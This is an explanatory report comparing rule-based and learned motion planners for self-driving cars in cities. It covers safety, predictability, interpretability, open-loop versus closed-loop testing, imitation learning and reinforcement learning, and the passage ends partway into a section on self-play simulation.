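# Learned and rule-based decision making in self-driving cars in cities: safety, predictability and explanation

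## How a self-driving car decides what to do

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a person at the controls, at least on some roads. Several times a second, a part of that software called the planner decides where the car goes next and how fast. Its output is a trajectory, which is a planned path with a time attached to each point to set the speed. Engineers can write the planner by hand as rules and formulas, train a neural network to produce the trajectory, or combine the two. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted on examples. Specialists disagree about which approach drives most safely in a city, and about how much it matters that people can understand why the planner produced a given trajectory.

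### A left turn, step by step

For example, a self-driving car might be waiting to turn left at a city junction in a country where traffic keeps right. The light is green but shows no arrow, so oncoming traffic doesn't have to stop and the turn is "unprotected". An oncoming car is 45 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h. A pedestrian is walking towards the crossing on the street the self-driving car will turn into.

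A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless taxi company Waymo, lists what each sensor adds. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras give the colour of traffic lights and the words on signs, and radar gives speeds and works through rain and fog. Perception software then turns the raw data into a description of the scene. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, this description contains the objects around the car, the state of the traffic lights, and an occupancy grid, which marks where things are and which areas the sensors cannot see.

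Prediction estimates how each object will move next. Here the oncoming car will reach the junction in a little over three seconds, and the pedestrian will probably step out. Autoware treats prediction as part of perception, while other designs group it with planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component that forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories.

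In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner's main inputs are the map with its lanes and traffic rules, detected objects, less processed obstacle positions for emergency stops, the occupancy grid, traffic light states, the car's own position, speed and acceleration, the destination, and a speed limit. The planner returns a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second. It also returns the turn signals and a record of why the car is stopping or slowing, such as the position of the obstacle responsible.

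How does a hand-written planner get from one to the other? Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, describe the usual three stages. Route planning picks the streets. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre: go, yield, change lane. In Autoware a module for intersections keeps the car waiting while an oncoming vehicle approaches, and also when a large vehicle hides part of the oncoming lane, while a separate module stops the car before a crosswalk that a pedestrian is entering. (Autoware's drawings assume traffic on the left, so its version of this scene is a right turn.) Trajectory planning then works out the exact motion, which Hu and colleagues write as an optimisation problem:

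minimise Σ J_k(x_k, u_k) + J_K(x_K), summing over steps k = 1 to K−1

Here x_k is the car's state at step k, such as its position and speed, u_k is the control applied at that step, and J is a penalty that engineers choose, for example for harsh braking or lost time. The solution must obey the physics of the vehicle, stay within limits on state and control, and keep every x_k in the free space, where there are no collisions. In the left turn, the oncoming car blocks a moving region of the free space. The self-driving car can either clear the junction before that region reaches it, if it can accelerate hard enough, or wait.

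Ideally, one calculation would choose both the manoeuvre and the exact motion. Hu and colleagues note that this is slow to compute, so in practice simple rules choose the manoeuvre first. According to Autoware's documentation, the behaviour stage, which makes this choice, doesn't know what the motion stage can achieve, so its decisions usually err on the side of caution.

The last step, control, turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with fresh sensor readings, and a new plan replaces the old one long before the car has driven all ten seconds of it.

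### From written rules to a single network

Planners differ in how much of the work a network does. Rule-based planners are at one end of the range, with candidate trajectories, constraints and costs all written by people. The optimisation above counts as rule-based even though a solver finds the answer, because people wrote the constraints and costs it uses.

A network can replace the planner while perception stays unchanged. The planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) takes up to two seconds of object tracks, the car's own motion, the traffic lights, the map, the speed limits and the route, and returns a plan for the next eight seconds of driving. It was trained by imitation learning, which adjusts a network until its output resembles recorded human driving. Any minimum gap it requires for a left turn therefore comes from the recorded turns, not from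 a written rule. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and training strengthens whatever behavior received a numerical reward. This is called self-play if copies of the same network also drive the surrounding cars. Both methods produce a learned policy, where a policy is any function from what the car observes to what it does.

The end-to-end model, at the far end of the range, is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and braking. In the purest version, described in Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the network does not detect traffic lights or lanes as a separate step, and it represents a pedestrian at the crossing only as a pattern of numbers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the label also covers many influential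 systems that keep recognisable intermediate products, such as objects or maps of occupied space, because training tunes all their parts together for the final plan. An engineer can inspect those products, but a correct list of objects does not guarantee a safe trajectory.

Hybrid planners combine learned proposals with hand-written selection, correction or checks, which makes it hard to classify whole cars as learned or rule-based. The labels fit individual components better. The default version of Autoware 2.0.0 has a rule-based planner, but its lidar object detectors are learned. Changing one launch setting swaps in a learned planner, and Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* shows that the trajectory from either planner goes through the same validator before it reaches control. In the driving software for Mercedes-Benz's new CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model for the core driving in parallel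 with a "classical" safety system. Waymo's cars have a network that generates trajectories and a separate layer that tests each one against physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so the system is not simply a learned planner with hand-written checks. It is more informative to ask which component determines the final trajectory, and whether that component's behaviour was learned, written by hand or both.

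Most working self-driving cars first used hand-coded systems, but learned systems are almost as old. In the late 1980s, a network called ALVINN mapped images of the road to steering commands. In 2016, PilotNet did the same on real roads with a modern network trained on human driving. Neither design could handle junctions, where the same view may call for turning left or going straight. In 2018, conditional imitation learning addressed this by also giving the network a navigation command. In 2023, UniAD trained detection, prediction and planning together to improve the final plan. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were building vision-language-action models, which can produce a trajectory along with text about the scene. Waymo, which had by then passed 200 million driverless miles, reported that it had merged its many specialised modules into a few large models.

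### Safe, predictable, readable, truthful

Arguments about these designs lean on five words that are easy to confuse.

Safety is a matter of how often the car harms people and how badly. No car achieves zero risk, so the working standard is a threshold, such as Waymo's "absence of unreasonable risk". A car is predictable if someone, such as an engineer or a pedestrian at the kerb, can tell in advance what it will do in a given situation. Its planner is interpretable if a person who inspects it can follow how it gets from input to output. Explainability is a weaker requirement than interpretability, because it requires only an account of the decision that a person can understand, which a separate tool may produce afterwards. That account is faithful if it identifies what really produced the decision, whether or not the decision was right.

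Suppose the planner at the junction follows one rule: turn if the nearest oncoming car is more than 40 metres away. Anyone can read the rule and foresee what the car will do, and the explanation "the gap was over 40 metres" is perfectly faithful. But the planner is unsafe because the rule ignores speed. The oncoming car in the scene is 45 metres away, so the planner turns, even if the turn takes four seconds and the other car will arrive in three.

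A network might correctly wait and print "waiting for the pedestrian" when it is actually responding to the brake lights of the car in front, and would have waited with no pedestrian there. The behaviour is safe this time, but the explanation is false. An engineer who trusted it would expect the car to wait for the next pedestrian too, when there may be no car in front. Guan and colleagues worry that when driving models produce language, the text can hide the real mechanism.

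Predictability and interpretability are also different properties, though the difference is less stark. Autoware lists fourteen modules that limit the car's speed for traffic rules alone, nine of them on by default. Each module is readable, but the people who wrote them may still be surprised by how they act together at a crowded junction. A neural network that no one can read could nevertheless behave very regularly.

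Hu and colleagues call interpretability an important factor in safety, and they have a point, since engineers struggle to debug or verify a system they cannot interpret. But this makes interpretability a means to safety, and whether safety requires it is an empirical question.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The evidence comes from two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the planner produces a plan for some moment in a recording of a human driver. The test measures how far the plan lies from what the human did next, typically as an average distance in metres, without the car ever following the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so the next scene depends on where the car went. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes both kinds for nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real driving, and includes two versions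 of the closed-loop test. In the non-reactive version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive version, a simple driver model controls the other vehicles, so they can respond to the car.

Real driving is closed-loop, meaning that every scene follows from what the driver did before, including any mistakes (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). Because those mistakes can injure people, researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulation.

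A plan can be very close to the human driver's and still end in a crash, partly because plans are scored by their distance from the human's. If the recorded driver let an oncoming car pass before turning, a plan that creeps one metre further forward while waiting scores almost perfectly, though that metre may put the front of the car in the oncoming lane. Waiting two seconds longer than the human did is harmless but scores badly.

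Errors also compound. A small deviation leaves the car at a position or speed that the recorded drivers seldom had. This is a case of distribution shift, where the policy is used in situations that differ from those in its training data. Its next output is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. An open-loop test cannot detect this because it puts the car back on the human's path before each new plan. The other cars in a recording also don't react to the self-driving car, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. A turn that cuts off an oncoming driver can therefore look fine if the recorded car happens to miss.

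In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small planning network that received no camera or lidar data. Its input was only 21 numbers describing the car's own recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight. On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, its plans averaged 0.29 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, compared with 0.37 metres for the best camera-based model in the comparison. Most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so continuing as before was a good guess. The command also helped, because the researchers derived it from where the human driver went next. They called their planner a toy that could not drive in the real world.

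Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests across seven planners. The planner closest to the human path, at 0.73 metres, had the second-worst closed-loop score, about 38 out of 100. The planner with the best closed-loop score, about 66, was further from the human path, at 0.92 metres. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. Seven planners are too few to distinguish this correlation from chance or to rule out a moderate link. *DriveE2E* (2025) found a partial link on more varied scenes. The planner furthest from the human path also drove worst, although the closest did not drive best.

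The poor match between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving may come less from replay than from the distance measure. When Wang and colleagues used open-loop scores based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress, the rank correlation with closed-loop driving rose to 0.90 across eight planners, though the group of planners was partly different. The remaining mismatches came largely from caution. One planner had the best collision and road-keeping scores of the eight but ranked only fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points.

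Closed-loop results also need to be interpreted with care. Wang and colleagues report that scores vary by around five points between runs of the same model, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. nuPlan also gives the planner a perfect description of the scene, with no missed pedestrians or map errors, so its scores measure only planning.

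## The case for written rules

Written rules can cover situations that nobody recorded, where a planner trained by imitation has no examples to follow. A constraint such as "the car's outline must never overlap an occupied space" applies to a sofa on the road as well as a stopped car, provided that perception marks the space as occupied. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether planners obey road signs, similarly contrasts rule-based planners, in which engineers can enforce a constraint directly, with learned planners, which usually learn traffic law only implicitly or depend on a filter afterwards.

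Defenders of written rules also value being able to correct mistakes. If the car brakes too late, an engineer can look for the condition, distance or weight responsible, change it, and have a colleague review the change before it reaches the road. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) take the strongest position in *No More Traffic Tickets*. They argue that a car's compliance with traffic rules is fully controllable unless other road users break them, and that developers should ensure it with formal methods, meaning mathematical proof and checking against precisely stated rules. They acknowledge that many traffic rules are currently implicit and scattered through the software. More modestly, *A Simple Rule-Based Behavioral Planner for Urban Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2026) presents simple rules as a transparent, reproducible baseline and doesn't try to beat the best planners.

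### A driver in one equation

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is about as readable as a driving policy can be. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing devised it to simulate motorway traffic in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), and planner designers later adopted it. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing:

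a = a_max [1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)²]

s* = s0 + vT + v·Δv / (2√(a_max·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v0 its desired speed, s the gap and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap, s*, is the sum of a standstill distance s0, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an extra margin when it is catching up. The constants a_max and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate.

Take a car travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s. It is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 2 m/s. With s0 = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a_max = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s²:

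s* = 2 + 15 + 20/(2√3) ≈ 22.8 m

a ≈ 1.5 × (1 − 0.198 − 1.297) ≈ −0.74 m/s²

The car brakes gently because the closing speed adds 5.8 metres to the desired gap. Without that addition, the desired gap would be 17 metres and the car would speed up slightly, at 0.12 m/s². An engineer who wanted to cut T to one second could calculate beforehand that the car in this example would then roughly hold its speed.

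The squared gap term also helps when the car approaches a stationary obstacle fast. If the car needs a steady deceleration of d to stop in time, the model brakes at about d²/b. With b at 2 m/s², the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s² when d is 1 m/s², leaving harder braking for later. When d is 3 m/s², it brakes at 4.5 m/s², which is harder than necessary and brings the situation back under control. Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free for this reason, but they are describing a simulated car that follows one leader in one lane and has brakes that deliver whatever deceleration the equation gives.

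### From the equation to a planner

IDM sets only the speed along a given line. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* introduced PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses IDM to generate several candidate trajectories and then picks one.

The planner first searches the map's network of lanes for a route and uses the centreline of those lanes as its reference. It then forecasts where every other road user will be over the next eight seconds, assuming each keeps its present speed and direction. This method is crude because it predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb, about to step out, will stay there.

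Next come the proposals. The designers found that any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others, so PDM-Closed runs IDM at five of them: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit. It combines each speed with three lateral positions, on the centreline and one metre to either side, which gives 15 proposals of four seconds each. The planner simulates how the car's controller and steering would actually follow each proposal, because a car can drift from its plan, and scores the simulated motion. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score in this form:

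score = C_collision × C_road area × C_minimum progress × (weighted sum of time to collision, direction, speed, progress and comfort)

The terms inside the brackets trade off against each other, but if any of the three multipliers in front is zero, the proposal scores zero regardless of comfort or progress. The planner selects the proposal with the highest score and uses IDM to extend it to eight seconds. If that proposal is expected to collide within two seconds, the planner replaces it with an emergency brake.

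Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, report that the emergency brake works only below 5 m/s, a condition that the main description of the algorithm leaves out. Anyone relying on that description would wrongly expect emergency braking at 50 km/h. Still, the condition could be found, and Le Large and colleagues removed it in their own system.

A planner of this type also leaves an unusually good record of its decisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) points out that the planner's active constraints, proposals, safety checks and score components are all causally tied to the trajectory it selects. An explanation based on this record is therefore faithful. For example, if the car slowed because the faster proposals scored zero on collision, the record shows those scores and the predicted collision.

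### Finding a way round

PDM-Closed stays within a metre of its centreline, so it cannot pass a van parked across most of the lane. Other rule-based planners search for a way round. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) divides planning between a path source, which finds where to drive, and a trajectory method, which sets the speed and how far the car departs from the path. Look implemented four of each and combined them into sixteen planners.

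The simplest path source follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* divides the area into half-metre squares, blocks those too close to a stationary obstacle, and finds the shortest route through the rest. That route may contain corners too sharp for any car, so Hybrid A* searches over headings as well as positions. It builds the path from short arcs within the car's turning limits and checks the car's whole outline against obstacles at each step. The last path source, RRT*, grows a tree of randomly sampled positions and keeps rewiring it to find shorter connections.

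Given a path, a lattice planner generates a family of smooth curves that end at different sideways offsets, times and speeds. It adds options for stopping and for following the car in front, discards the curves that collide, and returns the lowest-cost curve that remains. An optimisation planner adjusts the controls in small steps to reduce a total cost, as in the formula for trajectory planning given earlier. Passing the van on the left and on the right may both be good plans, but the planner can get stuck on one side because every plan in between hits the van, so small improvements never lead to the other side. Look's version starts from several guesses, including the path shifted left or right and plain braking, and keeps the lowest-cost collision-free result.

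Another trajectory method keeps the path fixed and searches a grid of distance against time. In the unprotected left turn, the oncoming car blocks the part of the grid where both cars would be in the junction at once. The turning car goes first if its speed profile passes the blocked part on one side, and yields if it passes on the other. The fourth method, the dynamic window approach, considers only the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach in the next half second, and rejects any arc on which it could not stop before an obstacle.

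These planners contain judgements that a reader can find and question. Look's planners normally treat a stationary vehicle as an obstacle to drive around, but if it is centred in the lane and aligned with it, they treat it as something to follow, because it may be waiting in traffic. That is sensible in a queue but wrong if the vehicle is a delivery van parked neatly in the lane. People wrote the planners' structure, but the cost weights and safety margins are harder to question because Look tuned them by random search, which tries many settings on training scenes and keeps the ones that score best.

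### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a van is parked beside a solid line that the car may not cross. To obey the line, the car must either wait indefinitely or squeeze past the van. Planners commonly give each violation a weight and minimise the total, but Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that good weights vary between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. A large enough gain in progress can also outweigh the violation of a more important rule.

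The alternative is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might measure the time spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. If the ranking is strict, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

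One of their examples, adapted here to the van, has four options and four rules:

| Option | Remains blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the van | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes | short |
| Cross the line | no | yes | no | long |
| Cross it and swing wide | no | yes | no | longest |

A car that ranks avoiding blockage first and path length last can pass a stationary vehicle in two ways, depending on the order of the rules in between. It crosses the line without swinging wide if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and squeezes past if the order is reversed. The nuTonomy planner did both when the researchers swapped those two rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks clearance from parked vehicles above lane keeping. In *Formal methods to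 comply with rules*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) give a similar ranking as an example, with distance from pedestrians above staying in lane, which is in turn above the speed limit. Aptiv's *Reaching safety at scale may involve some rule breaking* argues for such rankings in general, on the grounds that strict obedience to traffic rules isn't enough on real city streets.

Standard solvers minimise a single number, which makes them awkward to use with ranked rules. Halder and colleagues round each violation to a level and combine the levels into one cost. With levels from 0 to 31 and two rules, the combined cost is 32 times the level of the higher rule plus the level of the lower one. A single step on the higher rule therefore adds 32, while the worst violation of the lower rule adds only 31. Rounding hides differences smaller than one level, so a lower rule occasionally determines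 the choice when a higher one should. They ranked twelve rules this way and tested them on a simulated left turn at a busy junction. The car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and then braked hard when another driver cut in front. Across 1,750 scenarios, planning took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving one rule at a time.

A simulation by Censi and colleagues shows how much can depend on how the rules are ranked. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one of them on the wrong side of the road in the car's lane, and a collision is unavoidable. If the planner treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane because it has more room there to slow down before impact. If the planner ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, but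 with less blame. Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't make such choices alone. They want national or global regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability. They regard the order of the rule groups as open for discussion, except that human safety should come first.

There may be no single order of priority for traffic rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) concludes that when rules conflict, their priorities depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) reorders whole groups of rules by context. At a crowded junction, for instance, where hesitation can confuse other drivers, rules that keep traffic smooth and predictable become more important. However, this approach also requires someone to write rules for choosing which ranking applies.

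### How readable are the rules?

The claim of readability is weaker than it first appears, even for a short scoring formula. In Mosaic, which chooses between the proposals of a rule-based planner and a partly learned one, the weights are 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Suppose two trajectories pass all the safety checks and are equally comfortable. Trajectory A makes full progress but scores 0.7 on time to collision, because at constant speed the car would hit something in 2.1 seconds. Trajectory B has no collision within the three-second limit but scores only 0.55 on progress. Their weighted averages are:

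A = (7 × 0.7 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 14 = 0.850

B = (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.55 + 2 × 1) / 14 ≈ 0.839

A wins, but if the weight for time to collision were 8 instead of 7, B would win by 0.850 to 0.840. The log shows exactly how A won, but not why the weight should be 7 rather than 8. Le Large and colleagues justify the order of the weights, with the most immediate safety signal first and comfort as a tiebreaker, but not their sizes. PDM-Closed's score closely follows the metric nuPlan uses to evaluate planners. This explains where the score's terms came from, but doesn't show that they suit real streets.

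Rules in larger sets can interact. Suppose the van ranking gains a rule against collisions at the top, clearance still ranks above lane keeping, and a car is approaching in the opposite lane. The collision rule now stops the self-driving car from crossing the line. Waiting would be sensible, but it leaves the car blocked, and avoiding blockage ranks above clearance, so the car squeezes past the van. Moving blockage below clearance doesn't fix this, because the table also counts stopping behind the van as too close. Waiting and squeezing past therefore tie on clearance, and blockage decides again. A reviewer could miss this result even though all five rules are easy to read.

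Real traffic law is more complicated. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) examined Germany's duty to keep right. Drivers in built-up areas may choose their lane on roads with several marked lanes, except on motorways. Outside built-up areas, a road with three lanes in one direction has a separate exception for the middle lane. Another exception depends on traffic density, for which no usable number exists. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software in 2019 and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Halder and colleagues state that listing every possible conflict in advance is often infeasible.

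A rule's name can also mislead. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes a catalogue of 25 rules for evaluating trajectories. Its entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate, and two others measure similarity to a recorded drive. The catalogue documents this, but someone who read only the names would think the rules covered more than they do.

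Few researchers have checked whether people can read such rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that claimed interpretability for formal specifications and found that none had tested the claim on people. They then ran their own test with 62 participants, using signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "always stay in lane". Participants judged whether a set of rules guaranteed victory in a simple game of capture the flag, still allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. They were right 45% of the time. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. The most worrying result for safety reviews is that people tended to approve the rules. They did well on valid rules and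 badly on rules that permitted a loss.

This was a game, and most participants weren't specialists, so the 45% is weak evidence of how well a team of planning engineers would do with software it knows. The tendency to approve faulty rules is harder to dismiss, since reviews are meant to find them.

### What defenders can answer

Software can search explicit rules for contradictions, so no one has to hold 200 rules in their head. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* proposes doing this with model checking, which explores the possible states of a formal model. Engineers can also write exceptions into the rules as separate layers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework of this kind, in which a monitor can distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. The rules' weights are unexplained, but a learned planner also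 balances progress against safety, and it has no single number that a critic could challenge. The weight of 7 in Mosaic may be wrong, but anyone can change it and rerun the tests.

The best evidence for this reply comes from PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues traced its poor results in difficult scenes to specific design choices: it couldn't change lanes, it searched for possible paths only at the start of the drive, and its strict penalties ruled out some necessary evasive manoeuvres. Their own planner, RAD, searches for paths again at every step and includes the centrelines of neighbouring lanes, even those for oncoming traffic. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or direction. A reviewer can immediately see from that last change the need to ask how RAD distinguishes a blocked lane from a queue at a red light, since a mistake could send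 the car into oncoming traffic.

RAD also uses data, because some of its candidate trajectories come from clusters of recorded human driving. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that better rules will be enough for scenes that depend on social norms, ambiguous obstructions to the view or drivers negotiating the right of way, so they trained a network for those scenes.

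## The case for learned driving

Ghosh and colleagues use a network only for scenes they doubt rules can handle. Supporters of learned driving think such scenes make up so much of city traffic that a network should do all the planning.

Part of their argument is that city driving presents too many combinations of circumstances for engineers to write a rule for each. Ten yes-or-no facts about a junction, such as whether a lorry hides the oncoming lane, make 1,024 combinations. In Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London self-driving company Wayve, complains that many existing systems need "an army of engineers" to write their rules and still typically can't deal with the complexity around them. A defender of rules can answer that a single constraint against hitting things covers all 1,024 combinations. Kendall's point is more convincing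 for judgements that no general constraint settles, such as how far to creep into the junction or whether an oncoming driver who slows down is offering to wait.

Wayve also expects a learned planner to move between cities more easily. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a summary of an interview with Kendall by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, claims that Wayve's system adapts to new environments in weeks rather than years because its training data come from several countries and kinds of vehicle. IoT Insider reports that Wayve has begun carrying Uber passengers in London with a licensed driver supervising from inside the car. These supervised rides can't show how safe the network would be alone.

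Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues in a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples, reported in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Programmers writing rules for this would have to decide whether avoiding the puddle matters more than staying in the lane, and define "empty". A network trained on human driving learns the trade-off from what drivers did, though it can also learn to speed as they do.

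Motional, a driverless-car company, argues against hand-made interfaces between modules, although it grew out of the Aptiv self-driving unit that included nuTonomy, where Censi and colleagues developed ranked rules. In *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, Alexander Hu (2025) points out that each module in a conventional system passes on only the information that engineers selected, and that small perception errors grow as they move through prediction into planning. If the perception module describes a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed, for instance, the planner has no information that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Engineers could add a field for that, but only if they anticipated the need. Elluswamy wants training to determine what information is passed on. In an end-to-end model, training uses errors in the final steering command to adjust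 every earlier part of the network, including the parts that process images.

Motional's own planner is only partly learned. One network encodes the scene and proposes trajectories, an optimisation method adds more, and a second network ranks them all. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists the self-driving company Waabi among the developers of end-to-end models, along with Tesla and Wayve.

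### Copying human drivers

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats driving as a prediction problem. The training data are pairs of an observation o and the action a that the human driver took. Training adjusts the network to

minimise the average of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs

where π(a | o) is the probability that the network gives to the human's action. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. Planners that output a whole trajectory usually replace this penalty with a distance from the recorded path.

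Because the average covers only situations that human drivers reached, small errors can compound once the car drifts out of them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

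J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of the drive. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a learner that never recovers. It has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

For example, if a network has an error rate of 0.001 on the recordings and drives for 200 steps, which is 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, the bound allows up to the equivalent of 0.001 × 200² = 40 extra completely bad steps. Even a car that never recovered from its first mistake would average only about 19 bad steps, and a real car often does recover.

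Training that covers the network's own mistakes gives a much better bound:

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the network itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.2. Doubling the length of the drive raises this bound to 0.4, and the bound for plain cloning from 40 to 160.

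The comparison of 40 with 0.2 somewhat overstates the second method's advantage. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the odd positions that a half-trained network gets into than on tidy human driving. The value of u also depends on whether the car can recover from mistakes. If one wrong action puts the car in front of a lorry and even an expert couldn't avoid a crash, u can be as large as T, and the second method loses its advantage.

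Ross and colleagues get this coverage with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network drives, an expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the network trains again on the old and new data together. They tried the method on a racing game, where mistakes hurt no one. Developers of real cars also use simulation. Motional simulates several steps of driving so that its planner learns to correct its own errors. At first, this simulation raised the computing needed for training more than tenfold.

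### Learning from rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate the goals behind human driving. It searches for a reward function, a formula that scores what happens on the road, that would make the recorded drivers' choices the best available or close to it. A planner can then pursue those goals in situations that nobody recorded. In principle, this could settle whether time to collision should have a weight of 7 or 8 by finding the weight that best fits how people drive. But many reward functions fit the same driving. Even a formula that gives zero to everything fits perfectly, because it makes every choice equally good, so researchers need another criterion for choosing among them. The method also assumes that the recorded drivers pursued their goals competently.

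Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores well on a reward function that people wrote. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, the Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) apply it to driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy observes part of the state of the simulated world: the car's own speed and lane position, the nearby road edges, traffic lights and road users, and the route. It then chooses one of twelve actions, which combine four rates of change in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. The simulator advances by 0.3 seconds and returns a reward. Reaching a goal adds 1 point, while a collision subtracts up to 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. Smaller terms cover things like comfort and lane position.

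Training tries to increase the return, which adds up future rewards r with a discount γ:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward one minute away still counts for 82% of its value, so training encourages the policy to prepare for events far beyond PDM-Closed's eight-second horizon. In one test, the policy changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead.

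Policy updates rely on a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from each situation. Suppose it estimates 0.8 while the car waits to turn left. The car then turns, hits an oncoming vehicle at 10 m/s, and receives −4. This is 4.8 below the estimate, so the update makes that action less likely in similar situations. Actions that turn out better than estimated become more likely. GIGAFLOW uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, because a large change based on a few lucky or unlucky drives could ruin it.

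People therefore still decide what counts as good driving. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, multiplies six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, so a zero on any one makes the total zero, much as in PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed applies its score to 15 proposals while driving. Reinforcement learning instead uses the score as a reward to train the policy over millions of simulated drives, so a mistake in the score also affects what the policy learns. The trained policy can then act without calculating the score.

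### Self-play in GIGAFLOW

A simulator must also control the cars around the one that is learning. Replayed recordings don't react to it, and simple driver models such as IDM react in only a few ways. GIGAFLOW uses one network to control every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, with up to 150 in each simulated world. The surrounding traffic therefore improves as the policy does.

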